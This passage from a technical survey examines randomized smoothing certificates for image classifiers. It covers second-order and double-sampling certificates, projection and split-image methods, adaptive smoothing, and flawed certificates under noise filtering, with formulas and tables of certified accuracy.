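When f is the worst-case half-space, the winning label's share of the vote falls as fast as it can under Gaussian smoothing, with slope φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ at x, where φ is the standard normal density. If the actual slope is smaller, f is not a half-space and its true radius is larger than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how much larger a radius can be certified. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* presented the same certificate at about the same time.

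When both the vote and the slope are known, the worst classifier returns the winning label in a slab between two parallel planes and a rival label on both sides. Let w₁ and w₂ be the positions of the planes along the direction of the attack, measured from x in units of σ. They satisfy

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ‖∇p_A‖₂.

The certified radius is σr, where r solves

Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

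At the largest possible slope, w₂ goes to minus infinity, the slab becomes a half-space, and the formula gives the usual radius. A slope of zero gives the largest radius. The table compares the radii at these two slopes for a vote between two classes.

| p_A | Radius from the vote alone | Radius if the slope is known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.80 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
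| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The gain from knowing the slope is small when the vote is lopsided, as it must be for a large radius. Levine and colleagues call this a fundamental negative result because their formula is tight, meaning that no other argument can give a larger radius from p_A and the size of the slope alone. Even when the slope is zero, the wrong labels may lie in two regions on opposite sides of x. An attacker who moves towards one of them then faces roughly a half-space that holds half of the wrong votes, and halving the wrong votes adds only about 0.2σ to the radius at p_A = 0.999.

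A certificate that uses the slope can still fall far short of the true radius. In a one-dimensional example from Cohen and colleagues, the certified radius is 0.1 and the true radius is infinite. The slope at the certified point is zero by symmetry, and using this fact raises the certified radius only to about 0.43.

Estimating the slope also takes many samples. Both groups start from an average of noise vectors weighted by the output of f, an estimate that Salman and colleagues had found weak for attacks. Its errors add up over thousands of coordinates. To estimate the gradient's length, Levine and colleagues need a number of samples that grows in proportion to d, which the estimator in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* reduces to √d. Levine and colleagues also designed a variant of Gaussian smoothing whose sample size does not depend explicitly on d, but they describe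 the resulting improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as marginal.

### The direction of the slope

The gradient's direction does not improve the L2 certificate, because an L2 attacker can move equally far in every direction, but it matters in other norms. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* proves that the certified region is convex and symmetric about the gradient. The region is shortest opposite the gradient and can extend much further perpendicular to it.

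In an ideal case, using the gradient as well as the vote removes the √d penalty altogether. In the artificial dataset where one colour value determines the label and the other 150,527 are irrelevant, the vote alone certifies an L-infinity radius of about a third of a level. But the slope at x is as large as it can be, so f must be a half-space, and the gradient points along a single coordinate. With the exact gradient, one could certify the full radius of ½.

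A network that uses the whole image would gain much less. If the gradient's entries look like draws from a normal distribution, the angle between the gradient and some corner of the L-infinity cube has a cosine of about 0.80. Even for a half-space, knowing the gradient then multiplies the L-infinity radius by only 1.25.

The L-infinity certificate requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the number of samples needed to estimate that sum grows in proportion to d. The paper estimates that the whole gradient vector would take 10 billion samples on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. With 4 million samples per image on CIFAR-10, it reports a small improvement over ordinary Gaussian smoothing in L-infinity and a marginal one in L2. The gains were larger in L1, though uniform noise still does better there. They were also larger for attacks that may alter only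 the red channel, which is a weaker threat model because the attacker controls only a third of the coordinates.

The paper also makes a much stronger theoretical claim, that the derivatives of all orders of the smoothed score at x determine the exact set of safe perturbations. A Gaussian average of any bounded function is so smooth that its Taylor series at one point converges to it everywhere, so these derivatives determine the score at every other point. Therefore, no impossibility theorem like those of 2020 can hold for a certificate that uses all of them. The claim is correct but gives no practical method. On CIFAR-10, the second derivative of a score has more than nine million entries, and even the first takes too much computation to estimate in full.

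### Votes under a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* uses a second class probability instead of a derivative. The smoothed classifier still uses one noise distribution, P, but the certification procedure also runs f on copies of x with noise from another distribution, Q, and records the share q_A that get the winning label. It then finds the smallest share the label could have at x + δ under P, over all classifiers that match both p_A and q_A.

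The ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma handles one such constraint. With two constraints, the worst-case classifier returns the winning label where the density of the shifted noise is below a weighted sum of the densities of P and Q. Binary search finds the two weights, with an allowance for numerical error so that the radius remains valid.

In the most useful case, Q is P restricted to noise vectors shorter than some length T, set so that a fixed share of Gaussian noise at level σ, such as half, is shorter than T. In high dimension, T is very close to σ√d. The paper says f has the concentration property if it returns the correct label for all of these vectors, except perhaps on a set of probability zero. All of f's mistakes then lie outside a ball of radius T around x, so they cannot form a half-space that cuts into the ball.

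Under this condition, Theorem 2 of the paper certifies an L2 radius of at least

0.02σ√d

for every sufficiently large d. Dividing by √d leaves an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks with the dimension. At σ = 0.5 that would be about 2.5 levels out of 255 at any resolution.

The proof needs noise whose length varies. In high dimension a perturbation δ is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so adding noise of length ℓ to the altered image gives a point about √(ℓ² + ‖δ‖₂²) from x. The label is safe as long as more than half of these noisy copies stay inside the ball. Almost all Gaussian noise vectors have a length within a fraction of a percent of σ√d. A perturbation of length c√d therefore pushes nearly all the copies out of the ball, however small the constant c is, and information about the inside of the ball no longer helps.

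The theorem therefore uses a generalized Gaussian, with density proportional to

‖z‖₂^(−2k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ′²)),

where k is just below d/2 and σ′ keeps the mean squared length at σ²d. (These are not the generalized Gaussians of Kumar and colleagues, which treat each coordinate separately.) The lengths now vary widely, and the median length is below σ√d. With k = d/2 − 4, the setting for ImageNet, about 57% of the noise vectors are shorter than σ√d. The image can then move some way before half of the copies leave the ball. In the limit of high dimension this simple argument gives about 0.29σ√d, so the theorem's constant of 0.02 is cautious.

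### What the concentration condition demands

This assumption is much stronger than it sounds. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the ball has a radius of about 194, so the ball around any picture contains a uniformly grey image. If colour values have a standard deviation of 0.225, two unrelated pictures are typically about 120 apart. The ball around a photograph of a stop sign therefore contains most other photographs, and the condition requires f to return "stop" almost everywhere in it. A classifier violates the condition if it correctly labels even one photograph of something else in the ball, along with a tiny neighbourhood of that photograph.

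These exceptions have almost no probability under the noise, so an experiment can seem to confirm the condition. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reports that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the condition for a significant portion of inputs. But the theorem requires that there be no mistakes inside the ball, and sampling can only show that they are rare.

Because of this difference, the old limit applies again. For each distribution, the experiments used 50,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.0005. Even if every vote agrees, f may be wrong on a half-space that holds 0.015% of the noise. For the noise used on ImageNet, the smoothed label of such a classifier changes at a distance of about 4.4σ in any high dimension, and no certificate based on those votes can exceed that radius. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, this is equivalent to an L-infinity radius of about 1.4 levels,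 which shrinks as 1/√d.

The paper's simulations are consistent with this. Once they include sampling error, the radius quickly stops growing with √d, though more samples still increase it. The second vote can avoid the limits proved in the 2020 theorems only if we know something about f that sampling cannot establish.

### What double sampling gained

The second vote produced larger certificates. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with and without it. Both cases use generalized Gaussian noise and a total of 100,000 votes each. Each figure is the best over σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00.

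| Dataset and training | Certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise training | one vote | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet, noise training | two votes | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet, consistency training | one vote | 49.8% | 36.8% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, consistency training | two votes | 52.4% | 39.3% | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | one vote | 50.9% | 32.3% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
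| CIFAR-10, consistency training | two votes | 52.5% | 35.2% | 15.3% | 6.5% |

These gains are relative to results with the same unusual noise. With ordinary Gaussian noise and one vote, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0, slightly more than the 18.7% that noise training reaches here with two votes. According to the paper itself, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training gives similar or slightly better results. A plausible but untested explanation given in the paper is that existing training methods were designed for the one-vote certificate.

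*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), a replication, reproduced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 at the larger radii. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, it certified 17.5% with noise training and 39.2% with consistency training. The original figures were 17.3% and 37.8%, and one vote had certified 13.4% and 34.7%. The replication was less successful at small radii. With a third training method, SmoothMix, it certified 60.5% at radius 0.25, below both the original 64.7% and the 63.9% from one vote.

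### How much further measurements could give

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that one extra distribution Q can be enough for a perfect certificate in a two-class problem, if Q covers exactly the region where f returns a given label. Every vote under Q is then the same, which together with p_A determines f except on a set of probability zero. But choosing such a Q would require already knowing the region.

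In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues asked what one can do without that knowledge. They separated the noise that defines the smoothed classifier from the noise that a certifier uses to examine f. The certifier's noise is used only during certification, so it can come from any distributions without changing the classifier's accuracy. Their benchmark is the perfect certificate, which is the true lowest share of the winning label at any point within the given distance of x.

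Ettedgui and colleagues give an example with noise that is uniform in an L2 ball. Suppose f returns the same label everywhere, so no attack can change the output and the perfect certificate is 1. The vote shows only that f is constant inside the ball, so a certificate that uses only the vote must allow for the opposite label everywhere outside it. The guaranteed share is therefore the fraction of the shifted ball that overlaps the original. On CIFAR-10, a shift by a tenth of the ball's radius leaves an overlap of less than 1%. As d grows, the guarantee tends to zero, while the perfect certificate stays at 1. They prove the same kind of gap for cone-shaped decision boundaries, with a larger gap for sharper cones.

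They also looked for signs of this gap in three CIFAR-10 networks trained by Yang, Duan and colleagues. With uniform noise, the one-vote certificate can be the best possible at x only if the winner's share falls as the noise ball grows. When they enlarged the noise radius by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, so the certificate is not the best possible for those images. The test does not measure how far it falls short.

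In their main theorem, Ettedgui and colleagues prove that a finite set of noise distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to perfect. Their method covers the input space with small cubes and measures the vote in each, which amounts to mapping f. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. Splitting each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image into just two parts gives 2^3,072 cubes. They also show that prior knowledge about the decision boundary can reduce this number drastically. One way to get such knowledge for a neural network is to design the network so that its decision boundary has a known property by construction.

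### Projecting the image onto fewer dimensions

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, do this with a projection. Before classifying, they project the image onto a subspace with fewer dimensions, say k, and so discard everything perpendicular to it. The smoothed classifier cannot react to a change that the projection removes. If ordinary smoothing in the subspace gives radius R, the label is safe for every δ with

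‖Πδ‖₂ < R,

where Π is the projection. The certified set is a ball in k directions and unlimited in the remaining d − k, so its volume can be enormously larger than that of a ball. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes the contribution as a better lower bound on the certified volume.

Volume is a different measure of success from radius. The certified L2 radius is still R, because an attacker who can make any change of a given L2 length will choose one inside the subspace.

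The gain in L-infinity radius depends on the subspace. A random corner of the cube with sides 2ε has a projection whose mean squared length is ε²k. Some corner therefore has a projection of length at least ε√k, so the L-infinity radius cannot exceed R/√k. A subspace made of k chosen pixels reaches this bound. But if the subspace can represent a uniform brightening of the picture, the projection leaves that attack unchanged, and the radius is R/√d again. Coarse brightness is among the features that best survive heavy noise, and a projection that keeps it helps little against L-infinity attacks.

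### Voting on two halves of the pixels

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* splits the image into two sub-images and keeps every pixel. In each 2 × 2 block, the pixels on one diagonal go to the first sub-image and those on the other diagonal go to the second. A separate network classifies noisy copies of each sub-image, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest combined share of the two networks' predictions. This method is unrelated to the similarly named one that chooses σ for each input.

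Let p₁ and p₂ be the winner's shares in the two votes. An attacker who moves the sub-images by L2 distances a and b can reduce the shares to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − b/σ) at most. The winner is safe while these add up to more than 1. By the symmetry of the normal distribution, that is the case while

a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The perturbation as a whole has length √(a² + b²), which for a given sum is smallest when a = b. The certified radius is therefore

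R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both votes are 99 to 1, R is 3.29σ, compared with 2.33σ for ordinary smoothing. The extra factor of √2 is legitimate because each network is known to ignore half of the pixels, which rules out the single half-space across the whole image.

The factor does not grow with the dimension. The paper says that its upper bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two parts, and presents this as slower than 1/√d. With equal halves, the expression becomes 2√2/√d, which is the same rate with a larger constant. The L-infinity radius also increases by a factor of √2. With k parts, the L-infinity factor would be √k, but each network would receive a smaller part of the image.

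Ordinary smoothing can get much of the same benefit by adding more noise, according to the averaging argument in Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 7. If neighbouring pixels were identical, smoothing the full image at √2σ would give the same votes and radius. Neighbouring pixels in real images differ, so only an experiment can show which method does better.

The fairest comparison divides σ by √2 for the split method, so both methods need the same votes for a given radius. The table shows results for networks trained on noisy images, using the better of two noise levels at each radius.

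| Dataset and method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole image | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two halves | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| ImageNet, whole image | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, two halves | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% |

The split method gains most at small radii and loses three points on ImageNet at radius 1.5. It runs two networks for 100,000 votes each. Combining two networks tends to help even without a split, and the table does not separate that effect from the effect of the split.

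The paper's largest gains come from a version with a diffusion denoiser, which reached 67.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, against 57.8% for the whole image. These certificates do not follow from the theorem, because its proof requires each vote to be independent of the other half of the pixels. To improve denoising, the method recombines the two noisy sub-images before running the diffusion model, so each classifier's input depends on all of the pixels. The paper justifies this with an empirical claim about attacks, that an adversarial perturbation has only a minor influence on the denoiser. Without independence, an attacker can use the full length of the perturbation to lower both votes, and the factor of √2 disappears.

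### Two looks at the same image

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies computations that read the image several times, with each reading allowed to depend on earlier results. This is useful against L-infinity attacks because an attack's L2 length depends on how many coordinates the classifier reads.

Suppose a network first sees the whole picture with noise σ₁ and picks m of the d coordinates to keep. It then sees those coordinates with fresh noise σ₂ and classifies the picture. An attack of up to ε per coordinate shifts the first noisy picture by at most ε√d and the second by at most ε√m. Repeated Gaussian looks combine like perpendicular shifts, even if the choice of coordinates depends on the first look. For a two-way vote, the label is safe while

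(ε√d/σ₁)² + (ε√m/σ₂)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

For a change of 8/255 on ImageNet and a 99-to-1 vote, a single look at the image needs σ = 5.2. If two looks share the budget equally and a mask keeps a tenth of the coordinates for the second, the first needs σ₁ = 7.4 and the second needs σ₂ = 2.3. The second look then shows the important part of the image with less than half the noise of the single look, provided that the classifier can find that part through the first look's noise of 7.4.

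The impossibility theorems consider the same norm and attacker, and they apply to this method too. The two noisy pictures together are one random observation whose distribution depends on x, and the theorem of Yang, Duan and colleagues on useful smoothing schemes allows any such dependence. In the formula, σ₁ still has to grow with √d. The gain comes from the content of the image, since finding an object may take less detail than naming it, in which case it makes sense to accept more noise in the first look.

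### Keeping only feasible noisy copies

Most noisy copies do not look like photographs. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding the worst of them before counting votes can make the usual radius formula give false certificates.

Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies of an image and one label gets 90% of the rest. Then 9% of all the copies are both retained and given that label. The Gaussian argument limits how fast this 9% can change when the image moves, but not how fast the 90% can change, because the share of retained copies can change too.

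A one-dimensional example shows the error. Let σ = 1, and suppose the filter keeps only noisy values below −1, where f returns 0, or above 1, where f returns 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the two labels tie at the input 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that no positive radius computed from the retained shares alone holds for every filter. Moving the two retained regions further out makes the vote more sensitive to the input, so an input with a given majority can be arbitrarily close to one where the labels tie.

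They offer three ways to get a valid certificate for the same filtered classifier:

- Count discarded copies in the total, so that the shares are ordinary Gaussian probabilities, and use (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the shares of the two leading labels. In the example this gives exactly 0.1.
- Use a filter whose retained set is convex, such as the cube of valid pixel values. The usual formula then holds for the retained shares.
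- Prove a bound on the spread of the retained noise around every nearby input, and apply a version of Li and colleagues' Rényi certificate to the retained shares.

The problem occurs in published software. AuditVotes, a smoothing system, discards copies on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or less and applies the usual formula to the rest. Khilji and colleagues ran its CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25. Under the formula, 60.1% of images counted as correct and certified at radius 0.5. Counting the discarded copies reduced this to 32.0%, below the 39.2% for the same network without the filter. They also searched for attacks on 128 images chosen without reference to the network's output, and confirmed a label change within the claimed radius for 12 of them.

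Valid certificates for a filtered classifier also covered fewer correctly classified images than plain smoothing. The comparison used the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set, and a filter that satisfies the bound on spread. At radius 0.2, the Rényi certificate covered 892 correctly classified images, the certificate based on counts that include discarded copies covered 725, and smoothing without a filter covered 948. At radius 0.5, the figures were 381, 0 and 529. The threat model was the ordinary L2 ball throughout, so the filter added knowledge about which inputs are plausible without enlarging the certified set.

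### L-infinity certificates without noise

None of these limits applies to methods that use the network's weights. For a linear classifier that returns the sign of wᵀx + b, the exact L-infinity radius is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This formula gives the full radius of ½ in any dimension even when one colour value determines the label, a case where Gaussian smoothing falls far short. Deterministic methods for neural networks extend the calculation by following the whole L-infinity cube through the layers, without enclosing it in an L2 ball. Their bounds become loose in deep networks, and training the network to keep them tight lowers accuracy. The 1/√d limit is therefore specific to smoothing with class probabilities. Smoothing can still certify more images than deterministic methods at small radii on small images. In Blum and colleagues' comparison, it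 certified more CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 than any of the deterministic methods.
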